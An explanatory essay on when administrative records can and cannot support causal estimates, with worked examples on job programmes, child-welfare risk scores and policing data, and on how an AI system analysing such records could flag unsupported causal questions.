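# Training AI to flag when administrative data cannot support a causal answer

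## Administrative records and causal questions

Administrative data are records that an agency creates to run a service rather than for research. A benefits office opens a file on each claim to pay the claimant. Police forces log arrests, child-protection departments log referrals, and tax authorities log incomes. Governments increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse these records, and many of the questions officials ask are causal, such as whether a job-training scheme got people into work or whether a policy discriminates against some of the people it covers. Often the records cannot support an answer, however many there are, and an AI system that answers anyway gives officials a precise number for something nobody has measured. Training a system to flag such cases means teaching it to recognise them and report what is missing, while still answering questions the records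 can settle.

Statisticians add to the definition that the agency running the service controls how its staff collect and process the data, as in ESCWA's *Administrative data*, a glossary entry from the United Nations commission for Western Asia. A researcher who runs a survey chooses the sample and writes the questions. One who runs an experiment also decides, usually at random, who receives the intervention. A researcher who uses administrative data starts after the agency has collected it and has made none of these choices.

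ADR UK, a partnership that gives researchers access to British public records, explains in *Two sides of the same coin* that people enter administrative records by using a service, without having to agree to an interview. Its *What is administrative data?* gives exam results, hospital visits and tax records as typical examples. These records cover so many people that statisticians can publish figures for small areas and subgroups that a survey sample would not support, as the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation explains in *Administrative data (part 1)*. The data include only people who used the service, although ADR UK claims that they include everyone. A hospital, for example, has no records of people who fell ill and stayed at home. Agencies also define the fields to suit their own needs. *Hand writing administrative data* (2018), a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics,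 gives the example of a tax office whose definition of "employed" may not match the one a social scientist wants.

### Three kinds of question

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) sorts data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference. A job centre has questions of all three kinds. A descriptive question is what share of last year's trainees found work within six months, which the centre can answer by counting. A predictive question is which of this month's new claimants will probably still be out of work in a year. A causal question is whether the training raised the share who found work. The answer depends on what would have happened to the same trainees without the training, which no file contains.

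The job centre can check a prediction by waiting a year. Hernán and colleagues argue that this is why machines predict so well. Once someone has supplied a large set of inputs and outcomes, an algorithm to connect them and a measure of success, the rest can run without human judgement. A causal estimate has no such measure of success. The analyst has to add knowledge of how the system works, usually as assumptions that the data cannot confirm, so no algorithm can compute from observational data (data in which nobody controlled who got the intervention) how accurate its own causal answer is, even if every field is correct.

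Confusing prediction with causal inference leads to bad decisions. A previous hospital stay predicts death among patients with heart failure, but as Hernán and colleagues remark, nobody would propose to save lives by no longer admitting these patients to hospital. Fewer people would spot the same mistake in concluding that meetings with an adviser prolong unemployment because claimants who had five meetings stayed out of work longer than those who had one.

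### Risk scores and language models

Some AI models use administrative records to produce risk scores, which predict how likely a person or case is to have some outcome. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes how Britain's benefits department scores requests for advance payments by their risk of fraud. Problems arise when someone reads such a prediction as advice on what to do.

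Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write and run code on a table and explain the result in prose. Agencies are making it easier to connect them to data. For example, FedScoop reports that the US Census Bureau has published software that lets language models query some of its datasets. An official can ask a model any of the three kinds of question. The answers all come in the same confident prose, and nothing in the format distinguishes a count from a causal claim.

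Governments already use AI widely. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use it in at least one area of government, with less use in policymaking and oversight, where one would expect most of the causal questions. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That outlet puts the growth over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, based on a higher count for 2024. Castro (2026), in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, presents a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, more than 70% of whom used AI. None of these figures measures how often people ask AI systems causal questions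 about records.

### One table, two worlds

A causal effect is the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened to the same people without it. Suppose a job office has files on 2,000 claimants, and an official asks what its job programme achieved. Of the 1,000 claimants who went through the programme, 600 found work, compared with 400 of the 1,000 who did not. This difference of 20 percentage points is between two different groups of people, so it is not necessarily the programme's effect.

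In world A that reply is right. More people wanted places than the office had, so it drew lots. The two groups therefore differed at the start only by chance, and the 40% rate among those who lost the draw shows how the participants would have fared without a place. The programme raised the rate from 40% to 60%.

In world B the programme has no effect. Claimants chose whether to join, and motivated claimants were more likely to do so. They make up 75% of participants and 25% of non-participants. Motivated people find work at a rate of 70% and everyone else at 30%, whether or not they join. Among the 1,000 participants, 525 of the 750 motivated people and 75 of the other 250 find work, for a total of 600. Among the 1,000 non-participants, 175 of the 250 motivated people and 225 of the other 750 find work, for a total of 400. The office therefore has the same table as in world A.

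A little arithmetic shows where the ambiguity sits. Call *x* the percentage of participants who would have found work without the programme. The gap in the table splits into two parts:

(60 − *x*) + (*x* − 40) = 20

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the programme on the people who took part. The right-hand bracket is their head start, the advantage they would have had over the non-participants without the programme. The table fixes the sum at 20 but leaves *x* open. Worlds A and B are not the only possibilities. In a world C, every participant is motivated and 70% would have found work without the course, but the course takes up the time they would have spent on applications and lowers the rate to 60%. The table would be the same even though the programme does harm.

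| World | Participants' rate without the programme (*x*) | Effect on participants | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the office draws lots | 40% | +20 points | 0 points |
| B: mostly motivated people join | 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
| C: only motivated people join | 70% | −10 points | 30 points |

Analysts state their assumptions about such situations in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph of world B has arrows from motivation to joining the programme and to finding work, but no arrow from the programme to work. This is confounding, in which a common cause of the intervention and the outcome makes them move together without one causing the other. In world A the lottery decides who gets a place, which removes the arrow from motivation to joining, though motivation still helps people find work.

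### Why more rows do not help

A different draw of claimants would have given slightly different percentages. Statisticians call this sampling error, and it shrinks as the data grow. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 20-point gap runs from about 16 to 24 points. With a million in each group, it runs from 19.9 to 20.1. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the effect in world A, but in world B it gives a more precise measurement of the participants' head start. An analyst in world B who takes that head start for the effect will be more confident in the same mistake.

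World B lacks identifiability. An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, plus stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The effect of the job programme is not identifiable from the table alone, but it becomes identifiable if we also know that the office drew lots. That fact might be one line in a procedures manual, but it helps answer this question more than any number of further rows would.

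An extra column can help too. If the files recorded motivation, an analyst in world B could compare motivated participants with motivated non-participants and find 70% in both groups, then compare the rest and find 30% in both. The estimated effect would be zero, provided that motivation is the only common cause. But job offices do not usually record motivation, and adjusting for whichever columns are available can make the estimate worse. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy. Birthweight is associated with both smoking and infant death, but adjusting for it can mislead because smoking itself lowers birthweight. Among light babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, probably because a non-smoker's baby is more likely to be light for a more serious reason. An automatic procedure that adjusts for birthweight could therefore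 make smoking appear to protect light babies.

The analyst needs knowledge about pregnancy to decide to leave birthweight out, and the table does not contain it. Hernán and colleagues add that an algorithm without causal knowledge will never flag a variable that is missing from the data. They were writing in 2018 about algorithms whose only input is the table. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about job schemes and the people who volunteer for them, so it has information it could use to give such a warning. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so when an official gives it a table and asks for a number.

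### Missing files and misleading fields

A lottery removes confounding, but the analyst may still receive the wrong files, or the fields may not mean what they seem to mean.

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases that enter the data differ systematically from those that do not. Suppose the office filled 1,500 places by lottery, the programme had no effect, and 600 of the 1,500 participants found work, the same 40% as among everyone else. Suppose also that 500 of the 900 who did not find work had dropped out of the course, and that the office deletes dropouts' files. The table then shows 600 successes among 1,000 participants, or 60%, so the gap is again 20 points even though assignment was random and the programme had no effect.

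A measurement artifact is a pattern caused by how an agency defined, recorded or changed a field, rather than by what the field is meant to record. The job programme's data would contain one if the office counted the programme's own subsidised placements as "work".

In February 2026, the US health department released a table of payments to providers under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The table had more than 227 million rows (Davis and Livshen, *Over easy or undercooked?*, 2026). Elon Musk announced that "the level of fraud is easy to identify" (Axios, *Musk declares victory with Medicaid data release*, 2026). Within days, people had run the table through Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and posted lists of suspect providers (blog post, *US Medicaid data gets DOGE'd*, 2026).

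*What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don't Tell Us* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, gives ordinary explanations for much of what looks suspicious in that table. Personal care is the largest item of spending, but one billing code for it covers anything from 15 minutes to a whole day, while psychotherapy has separate codes for sessions of 30, 45 and 60 minutes. The table also leaves out hospitals and other institutions, and personal care would not be the largest item if they were included. Ten of the 20 largest "providers" in the government's own example are state or local agencies. The table doesn't give the number of people enrolled in each state, so a rise in spending could mean more patients.

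Measuring the level of fraud is a descriptive task, in principle easier than a causal one, but 227 million rows were still not enough to do it. The Economic Standard reported that by 27 February the department had taken the dataset down "while we make improvements".

### Estimate, range or abstention

An analyst, human or machine, who receives the job office's table and the official's question can respond in three ways.

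If the procedures manual shows that the office drew lots, and none of the drop-outs' files are missing, the AI should estimate that the programme raised the share in work by about 20 percentage points, give or take four. Further hedging would mislead the official.

Where the manual lacks this information, the analyst may still be able to give a conditional answer or bounds. A conditional answer ties the number to an assumption that the official can judge. Here, the effect is the 20-point gap minus the head start, so if claimants of the kind who join would have found work at 50% anyway, the effect is 10 points. Bounds are the range of effects compatible with the data and the stated assumptions when these don't determine a single value. If we assume the head start is between zero and 20 points, the effect is also between zero and 20. That range may be enough for an official who only needs to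 know whether the programme does harm, but useless to one who has to decide whether it is worth its cost.

The remaining response is abstention, which means declining to give the requested estimate or verdict. To be useful, an abstention needs a flag, which is a statement that the data do not support the requested causal answer and that names the threat and the missing information. For the job programme, a flag might read: "I cannot estimate the programme's effect from these files, because claimants may have chosen whether to join and the keener ones would have found work anyway. I would need the rule by which the office gave out places, or a record of each claimant's job prospects before the programme began." The official then knows which document to look for. Along with the flag, the official can still have the descriptive answer that 60% of participants and 40% of the others found work.

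Teaching an AI to abstain every time would be easy, and the AI would never report a false effect. But abstaining would be wrong in world A, where the evidence does support an answer. This error is called over-refusal, and statisticians have some experience of it. Hernán and colleagues recount how the founders of modern statistics, early in the twentieth century, ruled that only randomised experiments could support causal conclusions. Scientists kept trying to answer causal questions with other data, but without adequate training, and a generation of doctors came to believe that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women against heart disease. A stock warning that correlation is not causation has a similar weakness. Its wording is the same whether the programme works or does nothing, so the official who reads it learns nothing about whether the programme works.

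## Confounding: when past interventions shape the outcomes a model learns from

In world B of the job programme, confounding arose because motivated claimants volunteered. Agencies also create confounding by giving help or scrutiny to people they already think are at risk. A job adviser arranges extra meetings for claimants who seem to be struggling, and child-protection staff send investigators to the families they worry about most. These officials act partly on what they see and hear. A hotline worker may notice that a caller is frightened, then enter only an allegation code and a decision. The danger to the child affects both that decision and what happens to the child later, but the database records only part of that danger.

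This can mislead an analyst in two opposite ways. Investigated families will probably have more trouble later than other families because the department picks those in most danger, so investigations may look useless or harmful. But if investigations protect children, the families that the department always investigates will have fairly good outcomes, and a risk score trained on those outcomes will rate those families as safe.

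### What a risk score learns

Suppose that, in a group of families with similar records, 40% would come back to the hotline within six months if nobody investigated, and 20% if somebody did. The department has investigated all of them, so a model trained on its files gives them a score of 20%. Suppose a second group, which the department has never investigated, would come back at a rate of 30% without an investigation. The model gives them 30%. If the department now uses the scores to decide whom to investigate, it will move its investigators from the first group to the second, and the first group's rate will double to 40%. The first group's score was accurate only while the department kept investigating those families.

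In symbols, let *X* be a family's record and *Y* the outcome, which is 1 if the family comes back and 0 if not. Write *Y*⁰ for the outcome the family would have without an investigation. An ordinary risk score estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome given the record. A screener deciding whether to investigate needs E[*Y*⁰ | *X*], the expected outcome given the record and no intervention. If the department investigates a share *p* of the families with a given record, then

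E[*Y* | *X*] = *p* × (rate among investigated families) + (1 − *p*) × (rate among the others)

Suppose the department picks families in the first group at random from those with the same record. The ordinary score is then 40% if it investigates none of them, 30% if it investigates half and 20% if it investigates all. The danger without an investigation is 40% in all three cases. When *p* is 1, that 40% appears nowhere in the data, and collecting more rows of the same kind would not help us estimate it.

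### Two models of one hotline

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) studied the problem using more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each call had over 1,000 features, such as the type of allegation, the worker's rating of the danger, and the family's history with the courts and county services. The outcome was re-referral to the hotline within six months.

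Coston and colleagues trained two models. The observational model learned from all the calls and so estimated E[*Y* | *X*]. The counterfactual model was meant to estimate E[*Y*⁰ | *X*], so it learned only from calls that the county had "screened out", or decided not to investigate. For this to work, investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome, and every kind of call must have some chance of being screened out. The features must also include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. No test can confirm this last assumption, but Coston and colleagues thought it reasonable because the features covered most of what the screeners knew.

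It is hard to say which model is better because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. The usual method compares each score with what did happen. If the department investigated a random 50 of 100 families from the first group, and 10 of those 50 came back along with 20 of the other 50, the overall rate would be 30%. The observational model predicts 30% and looks perfect. The counterfactual model correctly predicts that 40% would come back without an investigation, but it looks ten points too high. Testing on the screened-out calls alone avoids this mistake, but those calls may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

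Coston and colleagues instead used doubly robust evaluation, which has four steps:

1. Estimate from the features the probability *p* that the county would investigate each call.
2. Use a model trained on screened-out calls to predict *m*, the risk without an investigation, for every call, including those the county investigated.
3. Correct *m* wherever the county did not investigate. An investigated call keeps the value *m*, and a screened-out call gets *m* + (*Y* − *m*)/(1 − *p*). Dividing by 1 − *p* lets each screened-out call stand in for similar calls that the county investigated.
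4. Take the calls to which the model under test gave similar scores, average their corrected values and compare the average with the scores.

Suppose that *m* is wrong for the 100 families, at 30%, but *p* is right, at one half. Each of the 20 uninvestigated families that came back exceeds the prediction by 0.7, and each of the 30 that did not falls short by 0.3. The errors add up to 14 − 9 = 5. Dividing 5 by one half gives 10, or 0.1 per family, which raises the estimate by ten points to the correct 40%. Now suppose that *m* is right, at 40%, but *p* is wrong. The errors add up to 20 × 0.6 − 30 × 0.4 = 0, and dividing zero by the wrong *p* still gives zero, so the estimate stays at 40%. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two estimates to be right. It can still fail if both are wrong, or if the screeners acted on something that the features leave out.

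Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases, so they knew both outcomes for each one. The counterfactual model was better, but the observational model scored higher under the usual evaluation. Doubly robust evaluation was the most accurate. On the real calls, the observational model again scored higher under the usual evaluation, and the two models scored about the same in a test on screened-out calls. Under doubly robust evaluation, the counterfactual model scored higher, and the results showed that the observational model underestimated risk.

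That verdict depends on the same untestable assumption as the counterfactual model, so Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with later decisions by social workers. If the workers can judge risk, children they placed in foster care should have had higher scores than children whose calls the county screened out. The counterfactual model produced this order, but the observational model put more high-risk cases among the screened-out calls than in any other group. At the county's actual investigation rate of about half of all calls, the observational model would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, compared with 27% for the counterfactual model. This is good evidence against the observational model but weaker evidence for the counterfactual model, because a model that agrees with social workers can still be wrong about the children.

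The usual evaluation can also mislead fairness checks. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils would fail an exam without tutoring. Tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every boy who attends passes. The model then seems to raise more false alarms about boys, although it made no mistakes. Similarly, in the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race because the county was more likely to investigate cases involving Black families.

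### Grounds that the score cannot use

Sometimes an agency has recorded the reasons for its decisions but cannot use them in a score. Allegheny County recorded its hotline calls, but its software could not analyse speech while the screener was deciding. Race may also have influenced past decisions, and the designers of a score may not want to use it. Designers usually delete such data before training. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) shows that deleting it reintroduces the confounding.

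Suppose half the families in the first group were reported in an alarming call, and 60% of them would come back without an investigation. The other half were reported in a calmer call, and 20% of them would come back, so the average is still 40%. The county investigates three-quarters of the alarming calls and a quarter of the calmer ones. Among the families it does not investigate, only one in four had an alarming call, so their average rate is 30%. A model trained on these families without data on the calls will therefore underestimate the first group's 40% rate by ten points.

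The remedy has two stages. The first model learns from the uninvestigated families with the call included, finds rates of 60% and 20%, and applies them to every family, investigated or not. The second model learns to predict those results from the permitted columns alone and arrives at 40%. The paper's preferred version adds the doubly robust correction between the stages. A test on Allegheny data predicted which cases would be offered services if the county investigated, without using race or the allegations in the call. The estimated mean squared error fell from 0.290 under the usual practice to 0.249 with the simple two-stage method and 0.248 with the correction. Nearly all the gain came from keeping the confounders during training.

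None of this helps when nobody recorded the grounds. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (Kiani, Barton and colleagues, 2023) considers agencies that record less about children who stay at home than about those they remove. It uses data on children who were removed but went home within 30 days, since they have full files and the agency can observe their outcomes at home. The method assumes that the quick return corrected a mistaken removal. It would go wrong if the child returned because the home had changed, for instance because a violent partner had moved out. It also needs several offices, some stricter than others.

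### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The observational model was a research exercise, not the tool that Allegheny County uses. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the county's tool. Before August 2016, screeners could look up a family's history in the county's linked databases but had little guidance on how to weigh it, and they seldom learned how their cases turned out. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced that month, condenses the history into a score from 1 to 20 and does not use race as a predictor. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. The county does not use the score for allegations of abuse, which state law requires it to investigate.

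The first version predicted both re-referral and removal from the home. The county dropped re-referral because high scores "could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect", as its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Coston and colleagues had chosen re-referral because the data showed removals only for investigated cases. So the outcome they could study without an investigation was one the county considered a poor measure of harm.

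The current tool predicts whether a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. It therefore avoids mixing investigated and uninvestigated families, but Coston and colleagues studied the risk without an investigation. A screener cannot use the tool to estimate that risk or to judge whether an investigation would help.

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), treats the designers' technical choices as policy decisions. HRDAG (2023) quotes the audit's finding that some predictors put parents with disabilities under "permanent suspicion" with no means of recourse. An Associated Press review questioned the reliability of such tools and warned that they could harden racial disparities. The advocacy group NCCPR (2019) accepted an evaluation's finding that the racial gap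 in opening cases had narrowed, but objected that the county had done this by opening cases on more white children.

The county has published rebuttals, including one to the writer Virginia Eubanks. On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says her article contains "numerous inaccuracies". The county mainly argues, in the department's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, that critics should compare the tool with the unstructured judgement it replaced.

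That comparison is itself causal, so it can be confounded too. The department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) credits smaller racial differences to the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes", but a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of those changes. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change to screening that coincided with the launch. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. Before the launch, the county investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points, and by 6 points, or 65%, among the highest-scoring referrals. The county's summary gives 83% for that group.

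A better comparison was available for removals, because the county investigates abuse allegations whatever the score. A change in the county unrelated to the tool should also have affected the racial gap in those cases. Relative to those cases, the gap in removals fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size, though the result is only significant at the 10% level.

Their results also fit NCCPR's description of how the gap narrowed. The share of referrals that the county screened out and that led to a removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, which suggests that the tool brought in more high-risk white families. Whether this is a success depends on whether investigations do more good than harm. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above and just below the score threshold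 that triggers a default investigation, because families that close to the threshold should be similar. Children just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months, but their parents were more likely to go to jail. The study therefore supports the county on children's safety, at least for families near the threshold, but gives critics evidence of harm to parents. It also shows that investigations change outcomes, which makes records of past outcomes misleading.

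### Trials of similar tools

Randomised trials of similar tools avoid the problem of coinciding changes. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised 4,681 referrals in a Colorado county so that teams could consult a score for some families and not for others. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21%, although teams did not investigate more families, either overall or among those with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help as well as the risk. Racial and social gaps in harm also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount.

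Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment referrals fell. They found no sign that racial disparities widened. The placements themselves may explain part of the fall, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

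*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found a smaller effect in a quasi-experiment in a western US county where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Morning teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and treated high-risk ones no differently, and the effect faded with time. The paper also cites a study of 121 counties that found no clear effect on later maltreatment and a possible increase in interventions with poor families.

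The two trials are good evidence that a score can help people make better decisions. But they measured the effect of showing workers a score, so they do not show that a family with a low score would be safe if nobody investigated.

### When a prediction is enough

An ordinary prediction is enough when neither the decision at hand nor past decisions of the same kind affect the outcome. A benefits office that forecasts January's claims to plan its staffing does not need to know what causes them, because adding staff will not make more people lose their jobs. Coston and colleagues call such cases pure prediction, and in them E[*Y* | *X*] and E[*Y*⁰ | *X*] are the same. An ordinary prediction is also enough if an agency intends to carry on exactly as before and only wants to know how many cases to expect.

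Other decisions depend on the risk under one option, but not on the effect of choosing it over another. A lender needs to know whether an applicant will repay on the terms offered, as Coston and colleagues point out, but not how the applicant would respond to different terms. A child-protection agency with a duty to respond to every child in serious danger needs to know the risk to each child if it doesn't investigate. The reply fails here if past investigations have lowered the recorded risk, even though the agency doesn't need to know the effect of investigating.

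An agency that wants to prevent as much harm as possible with few investigators needs to know how much an investigation reduces each family's risk. Suppose a third group of families would return at a rate of 60% without an investigation and 55% with one. Their risk without an investigation is higher than the first group's, but 100 investigations would prevent only five returns among them, compared with 20 in the first group. An agency that used E[*Y*⁰ | *X*] to decide whom to investigate would choose the third group over the first and prevent fewer returns, even if its estimates were perfect.

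A better reply is that a score need not have a causal meaning if a trial has shown that using it improves decisions. That seems right for a tool used much as it was in the trial. But this argument does not justify following the score automatically, because the workers in Colorado also had information the score lacked. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions by the algorithm alone would probably have been worse than those of workers who had access to it.

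### What the model should report

Suppose an official gives an AI system the department's files and asks whether it can stop investigating the first group, since only 20% of them come back. If the department had left some of these families alone and recorded its reasons, the system could estimate the rate without an investigation and state the assumption that those records are complete. If it had investigated all of them, the system should report the 20% as a description of past cases and add a flag:

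"I can't tell from these files what would happen if you stopped investigating these families. You investigated all of them, so the 20% who returned did so after an investigation, and the rate may be low because the investigations worked. I would need outcomes for similar families you did not investigate, and the screeners' reasons for each decision, including what they heard on the call. A trial, or a score cut-off that decided which families you investigated, could also provide the evidence. Until then, I would not treat the low rate as a reason to stop."

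## Selection: records that exist only because an official acted

Allegheny County logs every call to its hotline, including those it decides not to investigate. Police forces don't log the people their officers see and leave alone, so their records begin when an officer decides to stop someone. If race influences that decision, comparing the people in those records can mislead an analyst about everything the officers do next.

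Suppose an official asks whether a city's officers use force more readily on Black civilians than on white ones. Over a year, the officers stop 200 white and 200 Black civilians for serious conduct such as assault. They use force on 40 of the white civilians (20%) and 60 of the Black civilians (30%). The officers don't stop white civilians for minor conduct such as jaywalking, but they stop 300 Black civilians for it and use force on 15 of them (5%). The stop records therefore show force against 20% of the white civilians stopped and 15% of the Black civilians stopped (75 of 500), which makes it look as if the officers went easier on Black people.

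The effect of race is the difference between the force officers used on the 500 Black civilians and the force they would have used on 500 white civilians doing the same things on the same streets. The officers would have stopped only the 200 white civilians whose conduct was serious, and used force on 20% of those, or 40 people. They actually used force on 75 of the Black civilians. Race therefore accounts for 35 uses of force, or 7 for every 100 Black civilians stopped, while the comparison in the file gives minus 5.

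The 300 minor stops are part of the discrimination, but they also make the officers look less violent by lowering the rate of force against Black civilians in the file. If the officers had stopped 1,300 Black civilians on minor grounds instead of 300, and again used force on 5% of them, that rate would have fallen to about 8%.

### Four groups of encounters

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, worked out when this happens and how large the error is. They study encounters, defined as any occasion when an officer sees a civilian, and ask what the officer would have done if a person of another race had been in the same scene. This avoids having to define what it would mean to change someone's race. The comparison also leaves out anything that happened before the encounter, such as a decision to send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods.

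Encounters fall into four groups, according to whom the officer would stop.

| Group | Stop a minority civilian? | Stop a white civilian? | Example | Who enters the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-stop | Yes | Yes | Assault | Both |
| Anti-minority stop | Yes | No | Jaywalking | Minority civilians only |
| Anti-white stop | No | Yes | Rare, if it happens at all | White civilians only |
| Never-stop | No | No | Nothing conspicuous | Nobody |

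The white civilians in the file come almost entirely from always-stop encounters, while the minority civilians come from both always-stop and anti-minority encounters. We can't tell which type of encounter a given minority civilian was in, because we never see whether the officer would have stopped a white civilian in the same situation.

Knox and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. Officers record every encounter in which they use force.
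2. Officers never stop a white civilian where they would let a minority civilian pass. This could fail if, say, an officer suspects a white person in a Black neighbourhood of buying drugs, but leaving out drug stops barely changed the results.
3. Force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in anti-minority ones.
4. Once the analyst has accounted for what the file records about place, time and circumstances, officers meet minority and white civilians in otherwise similar situations. It would fail if officers carried heavier weapons in minority neighbourhoods and the analyst ignored the neighbourhood.

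The fourth assumption is the most demanding, and testing it requires data on the people officers did not stop. Knox and colleagues argue that the file misleads even if this assumption is true, which they do not claim it is.

They reject two further assumptions that they think earlier studies made implicitly: that officers never discriminate in whom they stop, and that an officer is just as likely to use force in an anti-minority stop as in an always-stop encounter with the same recorded details. An officer's suspicion or fear can prompt both the stop and the force, and it is seldom recorded.

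### The size of the error

Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. Under the four assumptions,

gap in the file = effect of race on the minority civilians stopped − ρ × force rate among the white civilians stopped

In the example, ρ is 300/500, or 60%, and the force rate among white civilians is 20%, so the gap is 7 − 12 = −5 points. This comparison is wrong because it assigns each of the 300 people stopped on minor grounds a 20% chance of facing force if they had been white. Their chance would have been zero, because the officer would not have stopped them.

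A column giving the grounds for each stop would only partly help. The official could compare the serious stops and find rates of force of 30% against 20%. But the 300 minor stops would still have no white counterparts, so the comparison would leave out the 15 uses of force in them. In real files, the recorded grounds are also less reliable, because officers write them themselves and have legal reasons to make a stop look justified.

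The file gives almost no information about ρ. In the example, the effect of race is −5 + 20ρ points, which could be anything from −5 to nearly +15. The sign changes when ρ passes 25%.

If the official could learn from another source that ρ is 60%, they could calculate that the effect on the Black civilians in the file is 7 points. They could still only put bounds on the average effect over everyone in the file, because that depends on what would have happened to the 200 white civilians had they been Black. This in turn depends on how the 75 uses of force divide between serious and minor stops. The third assumption allows any division from a rate of 15% in both kinds of stop to all 75 in the serious stops, so the official could conclude only that the average effect, which is actually 7.9 points, is between 3.6 and 10 points.

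### New York's stop-and-frisk records

Knox and colleagues applied this method to a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, who had reported racial bias in lesser uses of force but none in lethal encounters. They re-analysed his data on lesser force, which covered roughly 5 million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013.

They took ρ from earlier research. A 2007 study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss compared stops with past arrests by race, precinct and type of crime. Knox and colleagues calculated from its results that differences in criminality could not explain 32% of stops of Black civilians. A 2016 study by Goel, Rao and Shroff found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white civilians and 2.5% of stops of Black civilians. If the Black civilians whom officers would have stopped regardless of race yielded evidence as often as the white civilians,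 at least 34% of stops of Black civilians happened because of race.

With ρ at 32%, the estimated number of Black and Hispanic civilians whom officers handcuffed because of their race rises from about 10,000 to about 56,000. The estimated number of times officers laid hands on someone because of race rises from 75,000 to 307,000. Of the 779,894 times officers used force on Black and Hispanic civilians, the uncorrected method attributes about 10% to race and the corrected method 39%.

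Analysts can also introduce selection. Knox and colleagues found that the original analyses of more severe force had dropped every stop in which officers used some lesser force. In the analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force from the data.

The 39% is less certain than the general result. The correction is proportional to the 32%, which comes from stops made in 1998 and 1999, before the period under study. If the true share were 16%, the corrected figure would be about 25%. Knox and colleagues consider 32% conservative, because past arrests probably reflect discrimination too. The fourth assumption also has to hold for the recorded circumstances. So the re-analysis shows that the uncorrected 10% could be far too low, but it doesn't establish the right figure.

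Knox and colleagues propose collecting better data by using traffic cameras to count the drivers of each race who pass the police, whether or not an officer pulls them over. Suppose that in our example the officers encountered 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians in similar situations. Those two extra totals are enough to reveal the bias, because we can now calculate that officers used force in 4% of encounters with white civilians and 7.5% of those with Black civilians.

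### The dispute over subset ignorability

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues replied in 2020 that worries about this kind of bias "may be misplaced". They ask the narrower question of whether, once someone is in the file, the next decision depends on their race. In one of their examples, an officer makes an arrest and a prosecutor then handles the case. An analyst who asks only whether the prosecutor discriminates may not need to know about people the officer never arrested.

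Gaebler and colleagues rely on a condition called subset ignorability. It holds if, among people in the file with the same recorded characteristics, the second decider would have treated each racial group the same on average had everyone appeared to be of one race. It doesn't require unbiased stops. It also doesn't require officers to meet people of each race in similar situations, which Gaebler and colleagues think is unlikely.

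In the worked example, 300 of the 500 Black civilians had done little, while the white civilians had all done something serious, so the condition fails if the file omits the grounds for each stop. If the file records the grounds accurately, the condition can hold among the serious stops, and the 10-point gap is then a correct answer to the narrower question.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that the condition would hold only by coincidence. If there are no anti-white stops, officers would have to be as ready to use force on jaywalkers as on people committing assault. If officers also meet people of different races in different situations, the error from that difference would have to exactly cancel the error from selection. Even randomly assigning civilians to encounters would not guarantee the condition, because officers would still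 choose whom to stop.

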